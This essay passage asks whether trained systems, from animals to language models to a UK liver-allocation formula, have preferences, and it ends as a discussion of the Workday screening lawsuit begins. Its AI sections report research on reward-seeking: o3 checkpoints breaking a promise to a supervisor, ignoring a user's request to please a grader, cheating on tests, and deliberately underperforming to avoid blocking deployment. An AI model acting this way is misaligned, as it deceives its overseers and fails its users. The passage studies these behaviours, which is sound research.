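A process can give its products properties that it lacks itself. Natural selection produced wings without having any, and it produced the monkeys whose brains hold a value for each target before they look at one, though it has no preferences of its own. Gradient descent follows a slope, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more probable. Neither procedure compares outcomes and prefers one of them, but that doesn't show that a model trained this way can't have preferences.

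The monkeys are a counterexample to the inference, but they don't show that any particular trained model has aims, since natural selection also produced oaks, which have none. To find out whether a model has aims, researchers need to know when a sorting process will build something that compares outcomes, and which outcomes that thing will favour. The first part of the answer for animals is that they benefit from rejecting a bad option before it kills them.

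### Taste and pain as stand-ins for natural selection

If a berry is poisonous, natural selection can remove the habit of eating it only by removing animals that eat it. An animal that finds the poison bitter spits the berry out and lives. The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like this sense of taste *vicarious selectors*, because they select among an animal's actions in place of natural selection, which would otherwise select among animals. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) also includes pain, fear and the hormones that monitor energy reserves.

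Heylighen traces value systems back to the first cells, whose membranes let food in and kept toxins out. A swimming bacterium does a little more, changing direction when the concentration of food around it falls. An animal with nerves pulls back when a thorn hurts it, and a more intelligent one sees the thorn bush, imagines the pain and walks around it. Heylighen counts all of these as value systems. In the terms used here, though, the membrane is a filter like Sober's toy, and only the animal that imagines the pain is clearly a chooser. His series is most useful as an account of how choosers could have developed from filters in small steps that each helped the organism.

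Vicarious selectors track fitness imperfectly, because each responds to a cue that usually went with survival or reproduction. Bitterness is a sign of poison, but some poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Heylighen compares these selectors to exam results, which stop measuring understanding well once teachers teach to the test. He thinks evolution handles the problem better than schools do, because natural selection eliminates organisms that systematically make the same mistake, and over time it has added many selectors that check one another without ever combining into a single score.

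But that correction is slow and works only on mistakes that led enough ancestors to die or lose offspring. It also needn't produce an animal that cares about fitness. A population can get better at avoiding poison over millions of years while its members represent only a nasty taste. Selection sorted animals by reproductive success and left them with a liking for sweetness and warmth and a dislike of pain.

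Heylighen regards reinforcement learning as another kind of vicarious selection, because feedback strengthens the responses that worked. But for a language model, the grader that scores responses during training is outside the model. When training ends, grading stops and the parameters stay fixed. The finished model will continue to select among its own actions only if it has acquired an internal substitute for the grader, as taste is an internal substitute for natural selection.

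He grants that language models have "acquired preferences", but denies that they have inherent values. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, whereas data centre staff keep a model running without its help. He infers that a model's goals come only from its users' prompts. He also infers that AI will tend towards flattery rather than domination, because people select it for its usefulness. The distinction between living things and models may matter for whether a model can feel anything, but it matters less for whether a model has preferences, because a preference learned from text or from scores can guide behaviour as well as an inherited one. The premise that people select AI for its usefulness is also doubtful, since training makes high-scoring answers more common, and answers only sometimes score highly because they are useful.

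### Turner's argument that training need not produce a wish for reward

In an influential essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a model trained by selecting for reward will not necessarily want reward. He defined a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing its task over finishing its task without reward, and argued that reinforcement learning will not generally produce one.

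His first example is a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the first bite, such as the thought that the shop is nearby. Few of these thoughts were about reward, and strengthening them doesn't add any that are. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have grown stronger too, which is one way people can come to seek reward for its own sake.

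Turner then imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen routines for recognising and picking up rubbish. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes its behaviour. It could press the button itself, but nothing in its past has strengthened a wish for button presses. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually make the robot care about buttons.

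Turner expects the robot to have aims and even to protect them. He denies only that we can infer what those aims are from the quantity that training selected for. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue it. As in the mazes with red doors, a robot that heads for red things can collect as much reward as one that heads for the goal or one that wants reward, and training can select for that habit as it did for copying hints.

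The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent acts to reach, from a success metric, which is used in learning to score what the agent did. People learn throughout their lives, so both operate in them at once. In a model whose training has stopped, only the target states still operate. Reward can therefore determine every update to a model without the model ever acting to obtain it.

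Turner's comparison between thinking about reward and thinking about a blue wall is weaker. He was replying to the suggestion that a young agent might think "putting rubbish away will lead to reward" and have that thought strengthened. He said an agent working in a blue room might as well think about the wall being blue. But thinking about the wall wouldn't help the agent with anything, whereas thinking about what earns the reward might help it on a new task, where it has no routine yet and has to work out what will count as success.

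Turner allowed for this possibility. He noted that training on many different tasks could repeatedly strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task-specific routine would be strengthened only on its own task. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens when the agent begins as a pre-trained language model. Both conditions apply to today's most capable models, which train on a wide range of tasks and start reinforcement learning after pre-training on text that contains a great deal about rewards and graders.

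### Models that reason about their graders

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied o3, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, during a part of its reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. They call it *metagaming* when a model reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its task, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge that their character couldn't have.

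Metagaming became more common as training went on. In tests of the model's ethics, the share of samples in which it remarked that the situation looked like such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this training included no ethics tests. On one task, metagaming rose while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't simply writing more. It also began to search its surroundings for a grading program. But its rate of misbehaviour showed no overall upward trend on the survey task that the researchers examined most closely, and successful cheating stayed rare during training.

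A model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what drives its behaviour, because it can mention a grader that has no effect and omit one that does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes internal evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader and pushed the model's activity away from it, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training. The same step failed in the maze study.

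### A toy model of when reward-seeking spreads

The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* asks when training should favour a habit of reasoning about reward over other ways of scoring well. It sorts all of a model's attempts into two groups, those that reason about reward and those that use what the essay calls local skills, such as a method that works for one kind of puzzle. The average reward is then:

average reward = share of reward-seeking × its success rate + share of local skills × their success rate

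The share of reward-seeking changes roughly as the replicator equation describes, growing while reward-seeking has a higher success rate than the alternative. But the success rates also change, because each group improves with practice, which it gets in proportion to its share. The essay calls the speed of this improvement *learnability*. Even if a rare habit starts with an advantage, the common method may therefore catch up before the rare one has spread.

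A simpler calculation than the essay's shows that whether reward-seeking or local skills prevail can depend on how fast they improve. Suppose that 1 per cent of attempts reason about reward and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while the rest use local skills and succeed 40 per cent of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of reward-seeking against local skills by the ratio of their success rates. Each group also closes part of the gap between its success rate and 100 per cent, in proportion to its share of attempts. If a group making all the attempts would close half the gap per round, local skills overtake reward-seeking after one round, with a success rate of about 70 per cent, and reward-seeking's share is back below 1 per cent by the third. If such a group would close only a hundredth of the gap, reward-seeking keeps its advantage and makes up more than half of all attempts by the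 fifteenth round.

On a single kind of task, reward-seeking can win by starting with an advantage that the local skills are too slow to overcome, or by starting level and improving faster. With many kinds of task, *transfer* also matters, meaning how far practice on one kind helps with another. Asking what the grader will check may be useful for writing code, solving equations and summarising reports, whereas a trick for one sort of equation is useless for the reports. If reward-seeking transfers well, each added kind of task speeds up its learning. The essay finds that a habit that starts very rare can take over if there are enough different tasks. Each tenfold drop in the habit's starting share multiplies the number of tasks needed by about the same factor.

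In further simulations from the essay, tasks differed from one another and learning transferred more between similar tasks. Reward-seeking still became more likely as variety increased, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

The argument depends mostly on those two conditions, which the mathematical model assumes. It also assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a model that is thinking about reward, which the essay describes as probably unrealistic. Readers raised further difficulties. One wanted the mathematical model to include the resources used in reasoning about reward, since they are wasted if local skills are enough for the task. Another thought that narrower drives might make the best strategies easier to notice. A third pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between tasks but isn't reward-seeking.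 The mathematics would apply to any widely useful habit. It shows how such a habit can spread, but experiments have to establish whether reasoning about reward is one.

A trait's starting share matters in other models too, as it did for the absent trait in the table that Soubki and colleagues trained. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer pattern, in which a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning strongly affect the result. A model trained on thousands of pages about AI systems chasing rewards already has some tendency to chase them when reinforcement learning begins.

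Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, with Apollo Research in December 2026. It is meant to let developers change the training pressure responsible for a trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. They tested it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If training is spread evenly over 50 kinds of task, a habit that works on all of them can be practised 50 times as much as a trick that works on only one.

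### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

None of this shows that a real model pursues its grader's approval. A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that scores well through habits learned in training, without representing any grader, is not reward-seeking by this definition.

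The researchers wrote thousands of imitation documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, and trained the model to predict their text. The documents described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks. They said what the grader rewarded but avoided describing any AI that complied, since a model might just copy that. The researchers used documents rather than stating in the prompt what the grader rewarded, because a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

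At first the researchers changed beliefs about one authority at a time, and the results were ambiguous. A model that learned that graders like single quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must endorse European law. The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other:

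1. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants single quotation marks and the leadership wants double ones.
2. A second copy learns the reverse, from a matched set of documents.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks.
4. The researchers subtract the second copy's rate of single quotation marks from the first copy's.

The model follows the grader if the difference is large and positive, and the leadership if it is large and negative. The researchers also tried replacing the leadership with the users of language models, or with an invented European law that they expected to matter little to a programmer. They repeated the comparison with two other harmless style choices, one about how to build a list and one about how to handle errors.

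To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. When the version trained to please the grader had to choose between the grader and the users on how to build lists, the difference was 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it leaves the method less well tested for users than for the grader and the leadership.

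They then applied the method to four *checkpoints*, copies of o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, all without safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies to cover every pair of authorities, every choice of style and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's pull relative to each of the other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The differences between users, leadership and European law stayed flat or changed comparatively little. A late checkpoint that was merely better at absorbing documents should have become more responsive to all four authorities, rather than mainly to the grader. The increase in the grader's pull was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

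### Broken promises

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice that can do harm. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per case.

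| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after being taught that the grader rewards dishonesty, but it had done so about as often before it saw any of the documents. Only the opposite belief, that the grader rewards honesty, made a large difference. So the late checkpoint had already been behaving as if it believed that finishing the task was what earned reward. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because both contained so much about keeping promises.

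In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission of defeat, concluded that the unit tests would fail, made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it illustrates the result but adds little to the evidence.

The promise task resembled the situations in the documents, which makes the result less surprising. But the late checkpoint also showed a much larger difference than the early one on a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

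The researchers then examined two models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests for higher scores. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average difference in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points when the model chose how to build lists. In a second open model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points. Nobody had trained either model to follow a grader's preferences about lists, so learning to cheat on tests had apparently strengthened something more general. The gap between the two models also suggests that similar training can have very different effects depending on the model's starting point.

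### Whether reward-seeking is a preference

A plain filter can't hold beliefs about graders, so the office's fixed spam filter would still give "prize" 3 points however many documents someone wrote about what its owners would do with the messages. The late o3 checkpoint, by contrast, changed its behaviour when researchers changed only its beliefs about what would be rewarded. Nobody rewarded it for single quotation marks or honesty during this change, so the new behaviour can't have spread through reinforcement. This resembles the devaluation test and the causal test of agency, except that the researchers changed the model's beliefs about consequences instead of the consequences themselves.

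If training gave the model one more rule, "do what graders are said to like", that rule would function much like a ranking of outcomes, even though a sceptic could say that following a rule isn't preferring anything. The rule would have to be general enough to turn a description of what earns approval, in any of several formats, into an action that the description doesn't mention performing, such as changing quotation marks or breaking a promise.

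On Spurrett's account, a preference also requires an internal state that represents the value of an outcome and helps to select the action. For o3, the evidence of such a state is indirect, coming from behaviour and written reasoning. The internal experiment used a different model, and a model that represents the grader doesn't necessarily represent the value of the grader's approval. Still, the late checkpoint meets the functional part of the definition on these tasks at least as well as many animals do, and calling it a filter would lead people to mispredict its behaviour.

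The experiments don't establish that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval as an end from one that seeks it to protect something else, for example to avoid being modified, but their measure can't tell the two apart. Similarly, a pupil who loves high marks and one who needs them for a scholarship will revise equally hard until the scholarship is awarded. The experiments also don't refute Turner's argument that reward won't generally become a trained agent's main aim, because a choice on one kind of task doesn't reveal a model's main aim. They do show a model choosing reward over the task, somewhat as his reward optimiser would. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewards honesty, it broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time, although it couldn't finish the task without the forbidden tool. Similarly, in one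 of the selected transcripts, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one after seeing a note indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers.

That transcript also counts against Heylighen's claim that a language model's goals come only from the user's prompt. So does an OpenAI test in which the released version of o3 found out that a high score would block its deployment. It deliberately underperformed in 10.8 per cent of samples, compared with 1.7 per cent for the version before the final stages of training, and its reasoning suggested that it did so partly because of the consequences for its deployment. Heylighen could answer that the model was imitating people who want to keep their jobs. Perhaps it was, but a preference acquired by imitation still affected its behaviour.

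It is unclear how far any of this extends beyond programming. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task, and expect that the same model might attend to graders when it writes code and rely on simple habits in conversation. OpenAI found that o3's reasoning about being tested also depended on circumstances. It increased over training when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would. Reward-seeking could still be a preference if it depends on context, since an animal's preferences may also cover only some of its options. But a developer who measures reward-seeking on programming tasks can't assume that the figure holds elsewhere.

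The effect doesn't appear in every model either. In December 2026, a student on an AI safety course tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not replicate (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Yet *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often a larger Olmo model remarked that it was being tested. Remarks about tests and obedience to graders may therefore develop separately, which is a reason not to treat the first as a measure of the second.

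The newest models cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A model would produce low rates like these if it had stopped trying to satisfy graders, but also if it still sought reward and had learned that graders now penalise cheating. Giving two copies of a newer model opposite beliefs about whether graders penalise cheating would help distinguish these explanations.

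## Where the priorities in a ranking algorithm come from

The program that ranks British patients for donated livers applies a formula to their test results, and the same results will produce the same order until someone rewrites the formula. Unlike the late o3 checkpoint, which changed its behaviour when researchers changed its beliefs about its grader, the program has no such beliefs. The order can decide who lives, and people had to choose what it would depend on.

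They can do so at five points, which the college with 100 applicants and ten places illustrates:

- **The quantity predicted.** The college could rank applicants by their expected final marks or by how much the course would improve them. The two lists might have different people at the top.
- **The data and the proxy.** A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that people care about, as marks are for learning. The college's records also cover only the students whom earlier tutors let in.
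- **The cut-off.** A minimum mark excludes some applicants before the ranking starts.
- **The number of places.** With 90 places, the order would matter only to people near the bottom of the list.
- **The decision to rank.** The college could hold a lottery instead, or admit people in the order they applied.

### How the liver scheme computes a score

In November 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the United Kingdom, set up a working group on how to offer livers to adults. According to the body's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group was told to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list.

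The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the NHS considered for allocating donor livers. Ranking by *need* puts the sickest patients first, ranking by *utility* those who would live longest after a transplant, and ranking by *benefit* those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. The charity points out that each goal would put a different person first. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated all three on patient records that hadn't been used to build their statistical models. A working group recommended benefit in 2014, and the national scheme began in March 2018. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and the centres offered them according to need.

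The scheme covers livers from donors whose brains have died. An offer to an adult goes through four steps:

1. Patients in the most urgent groups, such as those whose livers have suddenly failed, get the first offers.
2. If none of them takes the liver, a random draw assigns it to one of two lists. Nine times in ten it goes to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Otherwise it goes to patients with less common conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time.
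3. On the main list, the program leaves out patients with an incompatible blood group and those who weigh over 20 kg more or less than the donor.
4. It scores the rest, using 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor, and staff offer the liver to the patient with the highest score. If that patient's doctors decline, the next patient gets the offer.

The score, called the Transplant Benefit Score, is a subtraction:

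score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, explains how statisticians estimate the two halves. Each estimate starts from a *baseline*, a curve that gives a typical patient's chance of being alive after any length of time. For chronic liver disease, the typical patient is a 51-year-old man whose illness comes from alcohol. Statisticians then multiply the risk of death by a factor based on the patient's own test results. If 80 per cent of typical patients would be alive after a year, a patient with twice the risk has a 64 per cent chance (0.8²). Adding up these chances for every day of the five years gives the expected days alive.

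All five kinds of decision appear here. The working group chose the quantity, and the weight limit is a cut-off. The number of places depends mainly on donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Activity* reports 561 transplants from donors after brain death in the year to March 2025, when 662 people were on the active list. But people decided to reserve a tenth of the livers that reach this stage for the second list. They also decided to ignore waiting time on the main list because, according to the British Liver Trust, research shows that considering it helps with none of the three goals. Giving weight to a long wait for its own sake would add a fourth goal.

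### Why a five-year limit disadvantaged younger patients

The five-year limit can make a score based on years gained favour older people, even though the young have more years to gain. The invented figures below show how.

| Patient | Survival with the liver | Survival without it | Lifetime gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 30 years | 2 years | 28 years | 3 years |
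| Aged 65 | 12 years | 6 months | 11.5 years | 4.5 years |

The younger patient gains more than twice as much life but gets the lower score, because the formula stops counting after five years.

Real predictions follow this pattern. Records from Scotland's liver transplant unit show no difference in disease severity between patients aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over. Yet the formula predicted a median of 861 days without a transplant for the younger group and 263 for the older one. With a transplant, the medians were almost equal, at 1,573 and 1,599 days, because the formula caps predictions at five years, or 1,826 days. The median score was 706 for the younger patients and 1,317 for the older ones.

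Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that if nearly everyone's predicted survival after a transplant is about four and a half years, that part of the subtraction barely affects the ranking. The score then mostly measures need, although its designers adopted it to take more than need into account.

The designers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that the limit would understate how much younger people would gain. The BBC later reported, in an article quoted by the blog Super Punch (2024), that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system was saving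 lives.

The recorded reason for the five-year limit was the supply of data. Someone could also defend the limit on principle, because it counts the next five years equally at any age and gives older patients a chance that a lifetime total might deny them. But no one had to make that argument for a gap in the records to affect which patients got priority.

### Why cancer seemed to lengthen life

In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, published in The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported that the score had a stranger effect on patients with liver cancer. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, these patients rarely got livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

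To find out why, the researchers added cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease. That lowered their chance of an offer, because the formula predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant. The relative effect was 2.08 for a small tumour and 1.49 for a large one, where 1 means no effect.

The scheme used separate formulas for patients with and without cancer, which statisticians had fitted to different groups of people. Cancer patients often join the list because of a tumour while their livers still work fairly well. In the data behind the original formulas, the median level of bilirubin, which builds up in the blood as the liver fails, was 21 for cancer patients and 57 for the others. Each formula adjusts for bilirubin, but the two can still score the same patient differently. Narayanan and colleagues add that nobody could have spotted the fault by reading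 either formula alone. It showed up only when someone ran the same patients through both.

Earlier doctors' priorities can also enter through the data. Narayanan and colleagues recall a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients did have better outcomes in the data, but only because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. Similarly, doctors had generally given livers to the sickest patients, so the liver data didn't include how long those patients would have lived without a transplant. The statisticians tried to correct for this by giving some patients' records extra weight.

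A reader of the essay by Narayanan and colleagues objected that the low priority was partly justified, citing a reply in The Lancet. According to the reply, young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may be a good reason for some of them to wait, but it doesn't justify predicting that a tumour will prolong a patient's life.

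### How officials revised the formula

The scheme's monitoring committee had already noticed that few offers went to cancer patients, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a unit to update the estimates. In a 2021 paper, NHS Blood and Transplant compared 14 simulations that used the same 1,194 registrations and 559 donors. The simulations differed mainly in which years of data they used and which year's patients served as the baseline. Depending on these technical choices, a cancer patient came top for between 2 per cent and 24 per cent of donors.

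Cancer patients made up 21 per cent of the list. The unit rejected every version that put them top for less than 10 per cent of donors, because it gave them too little priority, and two versions that put them top for 23 and 24 per cent, because they gave them too much. It was also uneasy about the baselines, because few patients stay on the list beyond two years. It therefore recommended a version that used baseline curves built from published research and put cancer patients top for 15 per cent of donors.

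By the paper's uncertain estimates, this version produced 3,886 years of life, compared with 4,086 under the existing formula, and one fewer death or removal from the list. So the unit accepted about 5 per cent fewer years of life in return for a more even distribution. The score contains no term for even distribution, and that priority came from the people comparing the simulations.

They also knew that it would disadvantage younger patients, because cancer patients tend to be older. In the recommended version, people aged 17 to 29 received 37 livers, compared with 49 in the actual allocation, and people in their sixties received 240 instead of 208. The paper acknowledges this shift toward older patients.

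The new estimates took effect in October 2022, five months before the letter in The Lancet appeared. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that in May 2023 officials set the formula's weight for being in hospital to zero. The results since 2018 are mixed. The share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before.

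A wider review followed in 2025. Seven patient organisations complained in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that the five-year limit still understated the benefit to younger people, and asked for a score that includes quality of life. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose before the age of 40. In September, PSC Support's *NLOS* described the draft recommendations, which included a score based on need, no use of age without adjustment, a tool for calculating scores and an appeals process. The score based on need would replace the goal that the working group chose in 2014. PSC Support also reported that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

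Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, co-wrote the letter in *The Lancet* and had served on the unit that revised the formula. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant still described the Transplant Benefit Score on its website as the scheme's scoring system.

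### Cost as a proxy for need

In the best-known case of a misleading proxy, US health systems used a commercial program to pick patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the program's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital automatically put forward the 3 per cent with the highest predicted costs.

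Cost is a convenient proxy for illness because sicker people usually cost more to treat and insurers already have the figures. The formula left out race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

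Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected. In a simulated correction, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the share to 46.5 per cent. None of the new formulas they trained on the hospital's data reached that share. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group when the formula predicted cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

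The researchers then worked with the program's manufacturer and found that predicting health along with cost reduced their measure of bias by 84 per cent. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, demanding that it address the problem. A 2024 federal rule requires health providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

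### Whether anyone preferred these outcomes

A priority is *intended* if somebody set out to achieve it, and *foreseen* if it is a side effect that somebody expected and accepted. Bratman's second pilot, for example, expects that bombing the factory will kill people in the school beside it. Some priorities are neither intended nor foreseen, because nobody noticed them.

| Outcome | How it came about |
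|---|---|
| Livers go to those expected to benefit most | Intended by the working group in 2014 |
| Younger patients score lower | Foreseen by a patient group in 2015 |
| The 2022 formula gives older patients more livers | Foreseen and accepted by the unit that revised it |
| Cancer raises predicted survival | Apparently unnoticed when the scheme began |
| Sicker Black patients miss out on extra care | Apparently unnoticed by the hospital until researchers checked |

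The liver scheme also had a clearer example of an unnoticed priority, one that nobody had chosen. On 11 September 2019, an update for kidneys and pancreases introduced an untested change into the liver program. The change altered how many patients appeared on the program's lists, and staff removed it eight days later.

It is harder to say who foresaw the effect on younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues think the designers may not have realised how severe it was, and note that even in 2024 the designers discussed the five-year limit without mentioning age. A person can also want a result without considering what it will do to a whole population, as Darwin's pointer owners did. But the organisation had the patient group's warning on file from 2015 and could have foreseen the effect from then on, whatever its individual members had in mind.

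An outcome can therefore change category while the formula stays the same. The low priority for cancer patients may have surprised everyone in 2018, but the committee knew about it by the end of 2019, and the formula ran for almost three more years. During that time, people who knew about it could have given the repair more or less priority, even if none of them liked the result.

### Two opposite errors

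The liver program's ranking of outcomes came from the working group, so it is a mistake to say that the algorithm wanted older patients to have the livers. The mistake is easier to make here than with a pass mark, because the program calculates what would happen to each patient with the liver and without it, somewhat as the college tutor imagines how each applicant would get on. But the program fails the causal test, because if surgeons found a way to double cancer patients' survival after a transplant, it would produce the same list until statisticians fitted a new formula. Even if its calculation counts as a very simple kind of choosing, the ranking of outcomes still traces back to the working group.

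Treating the algorithm as a chooser also leads people to complain to the wrong party. Narayanan and colleagues recount how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, discovered the score by accident and asked the NHS to explain it. She was told repeatedly that she wouldn't understand. She learned how the score treated younger people from an online calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, another co-author of the letter in The Lancet. The Liver Advisory Group, which can change the formula, could have given her reasons for it, but the program had none.

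The opposite mistake is to say only that the program filters, which describes the software fairly but leaves out the people who decided what it would sort for. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* (2025) mostly avoids this by identifying the statisticians who develop the rules and the staff who code them, and by listing "significant adverse effects for some patients" among the risks. But it also calls the output a clinically agreed list. That phrase indicates that doctors approved the order but leaves out what they traded away, such as the years of life that the 2021 unit gave up for a more even distribution.

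In the same way, people can overlook the decision to rank at all. Narayanan and colleagues accept that hospitals need some system, since donated livers must be used quickly and doctors used to choose with little accountability. They worry that a formula favours whatever is easy to add up, such as years of life, over considerations such as whether a patient was born with the disease. The reader who defended the score answered that the older measure of need was a statistical rule too, and that scarcity makes some rule unavoidable. Both points can be right, because scarcity requires a rule but doesn't determine which one.

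People also make choices after the algorithm ranks patients. Transplant centres may decline an offer, and one patient's name came up for 34 livers in seven and a half years. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to regional centres, where doctors pick the recipient. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its members because it lets doctors make up for their low scores. A hospital that says it only followed the list also leaves out these decisions.

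We can judge a filter by its effects without knowing its history. A sieve that lets stones into the flour is a bad sieve whatever its maker intended. Attia and colleagues found one fault by running simulated patients through a formula, and Obermeyer and colleagues found the other by comparing how ill people with equal scores were. Neither group had to establish what anyone intended, and an outcome that nobody intended can still be unfair enough to need correcting. Legal responsibility for it is a separate question.

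But anyone who judges a filter by its effects has to choose which effects to count, as the working group did in 2014. The 2021 unit compared cancer patients' share of the offers with their share of the waiting list, while Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether patients with equal scores were equally ill. A liver formula that passes when judged by deaths within five years would fail if a patient group judged it by lifetime gain.

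## When courts treat a screening tool as a decision-maker

A company sued over the results of its ranking software can argue that the program only sorts people and that its customers make the decisions. Courts in the United States and the European Union have ruled on this defence mostly by looking at what job the program does and how much depends on its output. In a third case, about social media, the US Supreme Court considered the related question of when an algorithm carries out a human choice. None of these rulings depended on whether a program has preferences or intentions of its own.

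### Derek Mobley's hundred applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he has applied without success since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications. He sent one application at 12:55 in the morning and received a rejection by 1:50. In 2023 he sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

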